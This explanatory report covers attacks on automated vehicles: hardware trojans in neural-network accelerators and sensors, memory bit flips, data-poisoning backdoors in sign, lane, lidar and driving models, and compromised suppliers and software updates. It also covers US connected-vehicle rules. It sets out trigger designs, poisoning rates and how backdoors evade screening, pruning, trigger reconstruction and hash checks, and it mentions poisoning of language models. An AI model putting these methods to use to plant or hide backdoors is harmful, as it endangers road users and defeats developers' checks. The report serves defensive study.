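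The search that altered the fewest parameters was useless in practice. For a trigger covering 4% of the image, it altered only three, but the changes had to be very large. Accelerators typically store each parameter as an 8-bit integer, using 256 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest values. If all parameters lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. Changing one parameter to 3 doubles the range and therefore the spacing, so almost every other parameter gets a different integer. In the experiment, 43,739 parameters changed instead of the intended three. The researchers therefore used a search that penalised the total size of the changes, which altered 63 parameters for the same trigger but left the others unchanged.

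Warnecke and colleagues finally tested the altered accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. They used a larger trigger that covered 6.25% of the image. On a 75-centimetre-wide sign that fills the picture, this would be a square about 19 centimetres wide. With 30 parameters replaced, the trigger worked in 78.15% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered 8-bit network. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

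The researchers describe the 30 parameters as 0.069% of the total, which seems to refer to the final layer alone. They make up an even smaller share of the whole network. Replacing more than 40 parameters barely raised the success rate, which levelled off at about 83%.

These results come from tests on a public collection of German traffic-sign images with the trigger inserted digitally, without a camera or vehicle. With the tracker and the 41 independent frames from the earlier braking example, a failure rate of 78.15% would keep a car from confirming the stop sign on about 72% of approaches. Correlation between real frames could make that figure much higher or lower.

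The researchers loaded parameters by reconfiguring the FPGA and did not build a hidden interface for loading them once the chip is in a car. Most mass-produced cars would contain a fixed chip, which would need such an interface, and the 0.24% figure does not include it.

### Why checks on the stored model find nothing

A carmaker can protect a model with a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the model file. Altering even one bit of the file changes the hash, so the car recalculates it and refuses to run the model if the result doesn't match the original. This trojan would pass the check because it alters the parameters only inside the accelerator and leaves the stored file intact. Software that searches model files for backdoors would miss the altered parameters for the same reason.

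A better test is to run the model in ordinary software and compare its output with the accelerator's. Warnecke and colleagues expect this to take many comparisons, and it would not reveal what the trigger looks like. Comparing the raw scores might be quicker than comparing the final answers, because the trojan replaces the parameters whenever the target model runs, so some scores should differ slightly even on images without the trigger. But the test would have to take place on the affected car after the attacker had loaded the parameters, since the same chip would behave normally at the factory.

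The attacker needs access to the chip's design long before the attack, and later needs a copy of the model and access to the car. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations. But anyone with a copy of the model could also design a white-box sticker without altering a chip. The trojan's main advantage is that it might survive defences built into the model, such as adversarial training, although the researchers did not test this.

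### A trojan added by a design tool

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) modifies FINN, an open-source tool that converts a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. The modified tool adds a counter to the last layer, which calculates a score for each class. After a set number of images, the trojan raises one class's score so much that the network always chooses that class. In the most severe version, a ten-class image classifier's accuracy fell from 84.19% to 10%, the accuracy a network would get by giving the same answer every time.

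FINN checks its circuits by running a single input and comparing the result with the original network's. It resets the circuit before each check, so a counter set to five never gets past one. A test that ran a few dozen images without resetting would have exposed this trojan. An attacker could set the counter much higher, but users could still find the change by comparing the generated code with code from a clean copy of FINN. The two networks in the study were small classifiers, far simpler than a vehicle's perception system.

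### Trojans in sensors

A typical sensor converts a physical effect into a weak electrical signal, amplifies and filters the signal, and converts it into numbers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues added trojans to the analogue stages, which come before any digital security check. The attacker activates the trojans from outside with light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves.

One design adds a small circuit that activates the payload only when the signal has an unusual frequency or strength for longer than a typical factory test. A second design changes the values of existing components so that the sensor responds to interference it would normally reject. For example, a filter normally removes a rapid oscillation between +1 and −1 because it averages to zero. If the altered circuit blocks the negative half, the average rises to about 0.32, which passes through the filter as a false reading.

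The trojans responded to their trigger more than 95% of the time on average across 14 sensors of six types, and the design with the monitoring circuit never activated by accident. Noise, drift and response time changed by less than 5% on average. Some payloads kept the reading false after the outside signal stopped. An attack that uses only a laser or loudspeaker usually cannot do this.

A lidar's receiver also contains a detector and an amplifier, so a similar trojan might work there. Image sensors seem harder to attack this way because they usually have thousands of converters working in parallel, and changing one would affect only a small part of the picture. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) concerns lidar trojan malware that an attacker activates remotely with modulated signals. Malware normally means software, so this may be closer to compromised firmware than to an altered circuit. Little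 else has appeared on trojans in automotive sensors. The accelerator studies used development boards rather than the computers that carmakers install.

### Bit flips in memory

An attacker can also change a network's parameters even on an unaltered chip. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory so often that the charge in neighbouring rows changes and some bits flip. The effect depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit parameter might change 5 to 4, while flipping the highest would change it to −123.

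In 2019 Adnan Rakin and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. They simulated the flips and could choose any bits, whereas Rowhammer affects only vulnerable memory cells. Warnecke and colleagues consider the method unreliable and cite research in which a single flip could take days. It has looked more practical since 2025, when Chris Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor and reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 80 percentage points.

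The attacker must be able to run a program on the same computer as the network, but needs no accomplice in the supply chain. Defenders also have more options than they do against a trojan. Error-correcting memory repairs most isolated bit flips, and recalculating the hash of the parameters in main memory reveals the rest. Reloading the model from storage restores the correct values. None of these defenses would stop a trojan in the accelerator, because it changes the parameters after they leave main memory.

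### Logic, power and timing tests

Manufacturers test chips by applying inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that they choose these inputs to find manufacturing faults in the intended design, not extra circuits added to it. Trying every possible input is impossible. If a trojan responds to one particular 64-bit value, finding it could take 585 years at a billion values a second.

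Power and timing measurements can detect a trojan without activating it, because even inactive circuitry draws some current and can delay nearby signals. However, normal chips also differ from one another. If their power consumption varies by 3%, an increase of 0.5% can't be distinguished from that variation. The trojans in *FINN-Tro* changed total power by at most 9 milliwatts, about 0.5% of what the chip used. Clements and Lao expected small trojans to escape such tests for this reason.

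Testers also need a reference chip they know is clean. If a supplier puts the trojan in a licensed block, every chip contains it and they all give the same measurements. A designer could add a circuit that monitors the chip for changes, but a malicious foundry could disable that circuit.

### Comparing chips with their designs

The most direct way to find a change made at the foundry is to photograph the chip with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test of this method that Endres Puschner and colleagues published in 2023. They examined four chips from different manufacturing generations, labelled from 90 nanometres down to 28 for the newest and finest. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files, and the others looked for the differences without knowing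 where they were.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build a chip. The three changes it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner and colleagues hoped cleaner chips and better microscopes would solve the problem.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images, with less reassuring results. They scored the similarity of cells by the positions of their electrical contacts, which show up as bright dots. Two cells that match in 12 of 16 dots, for example, score 0.75. Some cells with opposite functions scored 1. In the 28-nanometre images, certain inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, had contacts identical to those of certain buffers, which leave it unchanged. The table covers the 24 changes in which one cell replaced another.

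| Chip generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found with the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method | Cell pairs with identical contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The newer method's perfect detection rate applies only to the changes from 2023, which did not use the most similar cells. To test a more careful attacker, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two lookalike cells in a 28-nanometre processor design, though they did not manufacture the chip. The swap made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. In a vehicle's computer, such a fault could let any program an attacker managed to run alter the perception software. The trojan had no trigger, so a test that tried a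 forbidden operation would have exposed it.

Designers can apply this defence before manufacture by excluding the nine cell types in the five indistinguishable pairs. Doing so increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by only 0.013%, and any use of an excluded cell would then stand out in the images. Many driving computers use much finer processes, such as the 8-nanometre process of Nvidia's Orin chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as chips shrink, but their evidence comes from one 28-nanometre library.

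Imaging of this kind destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a foundry altered 1% of a production run and inspectors imaged five chips, they would have about a 5% chance of including an altered one. Comparing a chip with its layout also cannot expose a trojan that a malicious supplier or design tool put in the layout itself. To find one, inspectors would have to work out the purpose of every part of the circuit.

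### The public record

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a trojan circuit in a mass-produced chip. The two best-known reports remain in dispute. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods said they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip with military uses. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass customers' security and said the researchers were describing an internal test function that it disabled before shipping. A forgotten or poorly protected test function would still be a security hole, but not a trojan.

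Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server motherboards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story. Bloomberg stood by it, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Even if true, the report describes an extra chip on a board, which is easier to add and to find than a change inside a chip.

The lack of confirmed cases would be more reassuring if people regularly looked for trojans. Few buyers image their chips, and they have no reason to start if a trojan never activates. States have also put great effort into corrupting hardware. In 2024, Israel hid explosives in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah bought and distributed to its members.

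A hardware trojan would rarely be the easiest way to attack automated vehicles, though. The attacker would have to prepare it years in advance, without knowing which cars would use the chip or which perception model they would run. A state might accept that delay in return for access that no software update can remove. For almost anyone else, it would be easier to corrupt the model or its training data.

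## Backdoors planted through training data and supplied models

The trojan in the Xilinx accelerator created a backdoor by replacing a network's parameters as they loaded. In data poisoning, an attacker instead alters some of the training examples so that the developer's own training produces parameters containing a backdoor. An attacker can also train the whole model and supply it ready-made.

### How altered examples create a backdoor

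Suppose a developer has 4,000 photographs of road signs. An attacker takes 40 of the stop signs, pastes a yellow square onto each and changes the label to "speed limit". The developer trains on all 4,000 photographs, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta\; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x\oplus T),\,y^*)\big].$$

The share of altered examples, $p$, is 1% here. $x\oplus T$ is an image with the trigger $T$ added, and $y^*$ is the attacker's label.

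The two terms barely conflict. For example, a network might use a single score, positive for "speed limit" and negative for "stop", with an octagonal outline contributing −4. To fit the altered photographs, it has to learn a feature that outweighs the octagon, and only the yellow square distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs. If the network learns to add 8 whenever the square is present, an altered sign scores +4, while an ordinary stop sign still scores −4. A few dozen examples can be enough because no clean example contradicts the new rule.

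Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer. If the poisoned network classifies 950 of 1,000 ordinary signs correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it labels 186 of 200 stop signs with yellow squares as speed limits, the attack success rate is 93%. If a network without the backdoor would have classified 955 of the ordinary signs correctly, the developer, whose test images contain no yellow squares, could see only a half-point drop in accuracy and would probably ignore it.

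### Sticky notes on stop signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated such a backdoor in a US traffic sign detector. They assumed that a developer had outsourced training to the attacker, who could change the training settings as well as the data. Their triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. Depending on the trigger, the networks labelled 90.3% to 94.2% of altered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network.

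Those averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb as the trigger. A developer who checked each type of sign separately could have noticed it.

The physical test was one photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The note needed no computed pattern, unlike the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed. An attacker who chooses the trigger before training can pick something plain enough to stay recognisable from different distances and angles.

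### Traffic cones and lane detection

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) triggered the backdoor with two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, at a set position near the lane line. They found no such arrangement in common driving datasets, so ordinary roadworks were unlikely to activate the backdoor.

Han and colleagues pasted the cones into between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images, or 0.6% to 2.8%, and redrew the lane lines in the wrong direction. They then trained four types of lane detector and measured the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. On ordinary images the average error stayed below 3 degrees. With the cones in view, it averaged between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees, depending on the detector. A car that holds a heading 20 degrees off for 10 metres ends up about 3.4 metres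 to one side, roughly the width of a lane. They also report a success rate of about 96%, but consider the angle more informative because attacks with the same success rate can push a car off course by different amounts.

Someone checking the images might notice the wrong lane lines, so in a second version Han and colleagues left the labels correct and exploited the way software shrinks camera images before training. Some shrinking methods rely mostly on a small share of the original pixels. By changing those pixels, an attacker can make an image that shows a right-hand bend at full size but a left-hand bend with two cones after shrinking. A reviewer sees a right-hand bend with a matching label, but the network learns to associate the cones with the wrong direction. This version produced average errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees.

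Han and colleagues tested the backdoors on two physical vehicles, including a development vehicle running Baidu's Apollo. In one test, a vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn and hit trees beside the road. Few backdoor studies measure how a whole vehicle responds, so this is valuable evidence, but the researchers report no success rate over repeated drives.

A later attack, BadLANE, uses mud on the road or lens as its trigger. Because the mud can have any shape, the backdoor still works when the car's viewpoint changes. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average success rate about 25 percentage points higher than earlier methods. But mud is common on roads, so such a backdoor might activate when no attacker is present. That would endanger more people and make the backdoor easier to discover.

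### Correctly labelled lidar data

Most lidar backdoors have relied on false labels. BadLiDet, from 2023, makes small changes to the raw point cloud and works on several types of detector. Parsons and Li (*Mirage*, 2026) describe both BadLiDet and an earlier attack that used a real object as the trigger and also worked in physical tests. They argue that attackers would struggle to change labels in practice because developers review them.

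Parsons and Li's own attack, Mirage, leaves every label correct. The attacker adds a cluster of 250 points to some of the cars in the training data. A car with an arbitrary cluster is still easy to recognise as a car, so a detector would learn little from the cluster. Parsons and Li therefore optimised its shape on a substitute detector until it strongly suggested a car. A network trained on the altered data learns to treat the cluster as evidence of a car, even when it appears on a pedestrian or cyclist. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack made the PointPillars detector misclassify 73% of the attack's targets, while performance on clean data stayed close to normal.

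Parsons and Li inserted the points digitally and leave open whether a real object would produce them. An object small enough for a pedestrian to carry would probably return 250 points only at close range. In some cases the detector missed the pedestrian altogether. Mislabelling a pedestrian as a car is less dangerous, because the planner still has an obstacle to avoid. Harm from mislabelling would more likely come from a wrong prediction of how the pedestrian will move, or from a tracker that discards an object's history when its label changes.

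Sensor fusion does not rule out backdoors. *BadFusion* (2024) describes a trigger that appears only in the camera image but makes a camera-lidar network resize an object's bounding box or miss the object. The attacker does not need lidar data recorded at the same moment as the image, because the method estimates it from the image.

### A backdoor in one subnetwork

A SuperNet is a model that can change its size while running by switching between many smaller networks, called subnetworks, which share one set of parameters. A car might use a large, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly through a storm and a smaller, faster one in clear weather. Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, showed that an attacker can largely confine a backdoor to one subnetwork, so that it works mainly when the car selects that subnetwork.

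The shared parameters make this difficult. When the researchers poisoned a SuperNet for traffic signs in the usual way, virtually every subnetwork acquired the backdoor, and a test of any of them would have exposed it. VillainNet changes what the training process minimises. In simplified form, the new objective is

$$\delta(s,s')\,L\big(f_{s'}(x\oplus T),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L\big(f_{s}(x\oplus T),\,y^*\big),$$

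where $s$ is the targeted subnetwork and $s'$ is another one chosen at random. The second term trains $s$ to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The first trains $s'$ to ignore the trigger. The distance $\delta$ runs from 0 for identical subnetworks to 1 for the most different ones, so the less $s'$ resembles the target, the more strongly training suppresses the backdoor in it. Someone who can only alter training images cannot make this change. It takes control of the training itself.

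According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, the attack succeeds 99% of the time and increases the work of checking a model 66-fold. Both figures come from the study but need qualification. On traffic signs, the success rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.6% across twelve targeted subnetworks and reached 99% for only three.

To estimate how much testing a defender would need, Oygenblik and colleagues drew 1,000 random subnetworks from each poisoned SuperNet and counted those that responded unusually often to the trigger. If 4 in 1,000 do so, a defender has to test 250 on average to find one. The table gives this average for three target sizes and four versions of the attack, which differ in how they measure $\delta$.

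| How the attack measures distance | Smallest subnetwork | Medium subnetwork | Largest subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance measure | 100 | 22 | 23 |
| Amount of computation | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| Difference in structure | 167 | 31 | 28 |
| Shared parameters | 77 | 36 | 250 |

The 66-fold figure is the average of these twelve numbers, seven of which are 31 or lower. It could be too low for a defender who tests subnetworks at random, because finding a backdoor with 95% certainty takes about three times as many tests as finding one takes on average. The researchers also used the trigger to identify affected subnetworks, and a defender would not have it.

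However, a defender has little reason to test subnetworks at random. Georgia Tech compares finding the backdoor to finding a needle among 10 quintillion straws, the number of subnetworks a SuperNet can contain, but a car can use only those its selection rules allow. If the rules allow 40, the developer can test all 40, and a backdoor in any other subnetwork would never activate.

The experiments do not support Georgia Tech's warning that attackers could take control of a robotaxi and hold its passengers hostage. Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers without using a vehicle, and digitally added coloured squares to 10% of the training images. Making a car misread a sign does not give an attacker control of the car, and neither source names a production vehicle that uses a SuperNet.

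### Backdoors in models that choose the manoeuvre

In end-to-end driving, the trigger can be another vehicle's behaviour. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the paths of one or more nearby vehicles to trigger backdoors in driving agents. The agents learned from recorded driving through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes. The attacker defines a sequence of movements in formal logic, and the agent learns to perform a chosen action after seeing it. To make accidental activation less likely, Chen and colleagues also trained the agents on similar paths that should not activate the backdoor. They tested five agents with six combinations of trigger and action. A search for suspicious patches in camera images would not find such a trigger, because each image looks normal.

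Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so an attacker can poison the text as well as the images. In 2024 Zhenyang Ni and colleagues planted a backdoor that everyday objects could activate. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the backdoor made the driving model accelerate suddenly in 92% of cases. The CHAI attack also needs only an object in view, but the object must be a sign with words that a bystander could read.

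In 2025, Ming Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor that slows a model's responses. They added faint reflections to some of the images in DriveLM's training data and put long, irrelevant passages before the correct answers. The trained models produced similar padding when they detected a reflection, so their answers arrived late. A test that checks only whether the answer is correct would miss this backdoor even with the trigger present, but a time limit would reveal it.

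### Access to data and models

Developers commonly hire outside companies to label their images, and Han and colleagues identify these companies as a route for attackers. The disagreement with Parsons and Li over label review is partly about how thorough the review is. If an attacker has altered 20 images and reviewers check a random 5% of the dataset, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the altered images. Even then, they may take a misdrawn lane line for an ordinary mistake and correct it without suspecting an attack.

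Parsons and Li instead consider an attacker who changes the scene by placing objects on cars that data-collection vehicles will pass. The same approach might work on recordings that customers' cars send to the manufacturer. But the attacker cannot choose which recordings the manufacturer uses, and modern datasets are huge. Poisoning 0.5% of a dataset takes 20 scenes if it has 4,000 and 50,000 if it has 10 million.

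An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more data. It is unclear whether perception models behave the same way. If they do, large datasets offer much less protection than they would if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

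Public data can be cheaper to corrupt. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired address controls the image that later users download. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of one such dataset for $60. General vision-language models often learn from such data before developers adapt them to driving.

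A developer who downloads a trained model takes on the risk that something used to make it was compromised. Organisations share trained SuperNets because training one can take more than a thousand hours of processor time. Checking the file's cryptographic hash does not help if the supplier planted the backdoor, because the supplier would publish a matching hash. An employee, or malware on the training servers, could also plant the backdoor, as Oygenblik and colleagues point out, and a later software update could install the poisoned model in cars already on the road.

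### Screening, reconstruction, pruning and retraining

Checking labels works against crude poisoning but not against Mirage or the image-shrinking attack. Reviewers could catch the image-shrinking attack by inspecting images after the software has shrunk them, though labelling companies normally see only the originals. Developers can also screen data statistically. Brandon Tran and colleagues showed in 2018 that poisoned examples often leave an unusual trace in a network's internal values, so a developer can remove the outliers and train again. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data that largely avoided this trace and did not require the attacker to control training.

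Trigger reconstruction looks for backdoors in the finished model. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every image to a given class, and repeats this for each class. If most classes require a patch of about 60 pixels and "speed limit" requires only 12, the model probably has a backdoor that targets "speed limit". The method becomes less reliable as triggers get larger. It also needs classes to compare, and a lane detector outputs lines. Han and colleagues point out that this rules out both Neural Cleanse and STRIP, a defence that checks inputs for triggers while the model runs. For a SuperNet, a developer would have to repeat the search for each subnetwork.

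Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks that responded only to the trigger. Two of them later worked with Kang Liu on fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then retrains it on clean data. They added the retraining because an attacker who expects pruning can move the backdoor into neurons that the network also needs for its normal task.

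Fine-pruning failed against Han and colleagues' traffic-cone backdoor. The backdoor still worked after they removed a few neurons, and when they removed more, the detector also became much worse on ordinary roads. They did not design the attack to resist pruning, so an adaptive attacker would presumably do at least as well.

Retraining can leave much of a backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a developer adapting a downloaded model might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network trained without the backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. When the attacker strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger before supplying the model, accuracy with the trigger dropped to 45.1%. Accuracy on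 ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which might have made a developer suspicious.

Training a new network from scratch discards every parameter the attacker supplied, but it does not help if the poisoned images are still in the dataset, because the new network will learn the same backdoor.

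## Suppliers, software updates and the rules on foreign vehicle technology

Even a cleanly trained model runs in a car that dozens of companies helped make. Some of these companies can still change their part of the car after it is sold, and the carmaker often cannot tell exactly what they changed.

### From the chip to the update server

A car's pedestrian detector depends on hardware and software from several companies. A chip company supplies the processor and a compiler, a program that translates the trained network into instructions for that processor. A lidar maker supplies the sensor with its own firmware, the built-in software that times the pulses and calculates the points. The carmaker or a software company trains the detector, usually with open-source libraries. Another supplier may combine these parts into an electronic control unit (ECU), a computer that runs particular functions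 of the vehicle. After the sale, the carmaker's servers send updates over the mobile network.

Dede, Naydenov and colleagues gave an early account of this chain in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They pointed out that most carmakers bought their ECUs from other companies, so one car could contain dozens from several manufacturers. Developers also used trained models from the internet with no guarantee of where the models came from.

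| Part | Who can change it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Designer, design-tool supplier, foundry | The buyer, with electrical tests or by imaging a few samples |
| Sensor firmware | Sensor maker | The carmaker, but mostly from the sensor's behaviour unless it has the source code |
| Open-source library | Its maintainers | Anyone, although few people compare the source with the finished program |
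| Trained model | Whoever trains or adapts it | The carmaker, with tests that may never include the trigger |
| Finished ECU | The supplier that assembles it | The carmaker, with tests of the whole unit |
| Update | The carmaker's developers, or an intruder in their systems | The car checks where it came from but not what it does |
| Car in service | Workshop staff or anyone else with physical access | The car, if it verifies its software when it starts |

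Public source code helps reviewers only if it matches the program people install. In 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public repository that reviewers would normally read. The backdoor targeted servers, but carmakers also build on Linux and on small open-source projects with few maintainers.

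### One update for a whole fleet

Dede and colleagues described a scenario in which an intruder takes over a carmaker's update server and distributes an image-recognition model that fails to recognise pedestrians. They rated the risk of the harm spreading as high, but as low for an altered road sign, which affects only the cars that pass it.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose a company has 100,000 cars, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault in a given year. About ten cars will develop one, at different times and places. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a compromised update disables the entire fleet. The expected number is still ten cars a year, but the company would have no failures in most years and, very rarely, 100,000 at once. Emergency services could deal with ten stopped cars much more easily than with a whole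 fleet blocking the roads of several cities. A shared sensor or chip creates the same risk, which can extend to several brands.

Carmakers protect updates with digital signatures. The carmaker calculates a cryptographic hash of the update $u$ and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature $s$. Each car stores the matching public key $k$ and installs the update only if

$$\text{Verify}\big(k,\,H(u),\,s\big)=\text{true},$$

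where $H(u)$ is the hash that the car calculates for itself. An intruder who controls the server but not the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a new file. The intruder could still send an old, genuine version with a known flaw, so cars also need to reject outdated updates.

Uptane, an update system for vehicles, uses two servers. One selects which update each car receives. The other lists all the genuine updates, and the carmaker keeps that server's most important keys offline. The car installs only software that both servers have approved, so an intruder who takes over the first server cannot introduce a new program and can at worst send a bad combination of genuine versions.

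A carmaker can also release an update in stages. If a bad update causes a visible fault in one car in 500 each day, there is about an 86% chance that at least one car in a first group of 1,000 will show it within a day. Staging works well against mistakes. In 2023 the electric-car maker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificates, which disabled the screens in some cars, but the company stopped the release before it reached most of the fleet. Staging does much less against an attacker who programs the malicious code to stay inactive until every car has the update.

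These checks don't help if the carmaker approves the harmful change. Dede and colleagues imagined an attacker who repeatedly shows cars a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". Each car stops and reports the odd sign, and an employee marks the report as a false alarm. The next model, trained on this poisoned data, learns to ignore such signs and reaches the fleet in a correctly signed update. The attacker then changes real stop signs to read "SHOP".

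### Break-ins to a car and a software company

The best-known remote attack on a car went through its entertainment system, not its perception system. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They used the entertainment system's mobile connection to replace the firmware on a chip that linked it to the car's internal network. The chip accepted the new firmware without checking who had made it. Miller and Valasek could then send false commands to the transmission and, at low speeds, to the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to install a fix, and the mobile network operator blocked the route they had used.

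Unlike a sticker on a stop sign, the commands to the Jeep controlled the car directly, without relying on any misreading of the road. Better training or an extra lidar would not have stopped them, but a signature check on the chip would have made the attack much harder. Engineers could fix the specific vulnerability, which made the remedy more complete than most defences against printed patterns. An intruder inside the car's network could also combine the two kinds of attack by altering camera images or detections directly, avoiding all the problems of printing, distance and light.

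The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network-management software, shows that a signature can prove where an update came from without proving that it is safe. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, inserted a backdoor into an update while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A carmaker with a compromised build system could sign and distribute a malicious update in the same way.

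A manufacturer can reach its vehicles through remote software updates, without a hidden backdoor. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese Yutong bus and a Dutch VDL bus inside a mine, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter reported that Yutong had direct remote access to its bus for updates and diagnostics, including access to the battery and power controls, and could in theory stop it. The VDL bus had no such remote updates. Ruter also found that the Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Yutong said it followed local law and used data from its buses for maintenance.

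Ruter's test showed that Yutong had this ability but did not show that the company had misused it. Any company that remotely updates its vehicles' driving controls, including Tesla, has much the same ability. The test is still better evidence than most claims about foreign vehicles because Ruter examined a particular bus and described what it found.

### The US connected-vehicle rule

US restrictions address the risk that a foreign government could order a supplier to misuse such access. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on vehicle technology with certain links to China or Russia. Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) explains that the rule is meant to prevent data theft and the remote manipulation of cars. The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, but BIS set later dates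 for its bans.

| Technology or company with the relevant links | What the rule does | From |
|---|---|---|
| Software for wireless connections | Bans the import and sale of cars that contain it | Model year 2027 |
| Automated-driving software | Bans the import and sale of cars that contain it | Model year 2027 |
| Hardware for wireless connections | Bans its import | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
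| Chinese- or Russian-controlled carmakers | Bans them from selling new cars with any of these systems, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Lidar hardware | No ban | – |

Under the rule, automated driving means a system that can do all of the driving, which is Level 3 and above. This excludes Level 2 driver assistance, although Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* calls it software for semi-autonomous driving. Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles* says that Chinese- and Russian-controlled manufacturers may not run commercial services with automated vehicles in the United States, which would keep out Chinese robotaxi operators. The rule exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected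 Vehicle National Security Concerns*, so it does not apply to large driverless trucks.

The rule doesn't cover lidar hardware because it defines connectivity to exclude equipment used only for sensing. Firmware is also exempt. A carmaker could fit a Chinese lidar to a driverless car as long as the automated-driving software that interprets the lidar's points had no banned links. This leaves a gap for sabotage, because malicious firmware could delete a pedestrian from the point cloud before the approved software received it. If a lidar company also supplied object-detection software that ran on the car's main computer, the ban would probably apply to that software.

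By December 2026 the software ban was affecting cars for the new model year. Engadget reported that Polestar, a Swedish brand majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely, could not sell its new models in the United States from 2027. Volvo, which Geely also controls, received permission to continue. Nobody has publicly explained why the two brands were treated differently. The Commerce Department does not publish applications or decisions, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what security conditions it imposes.

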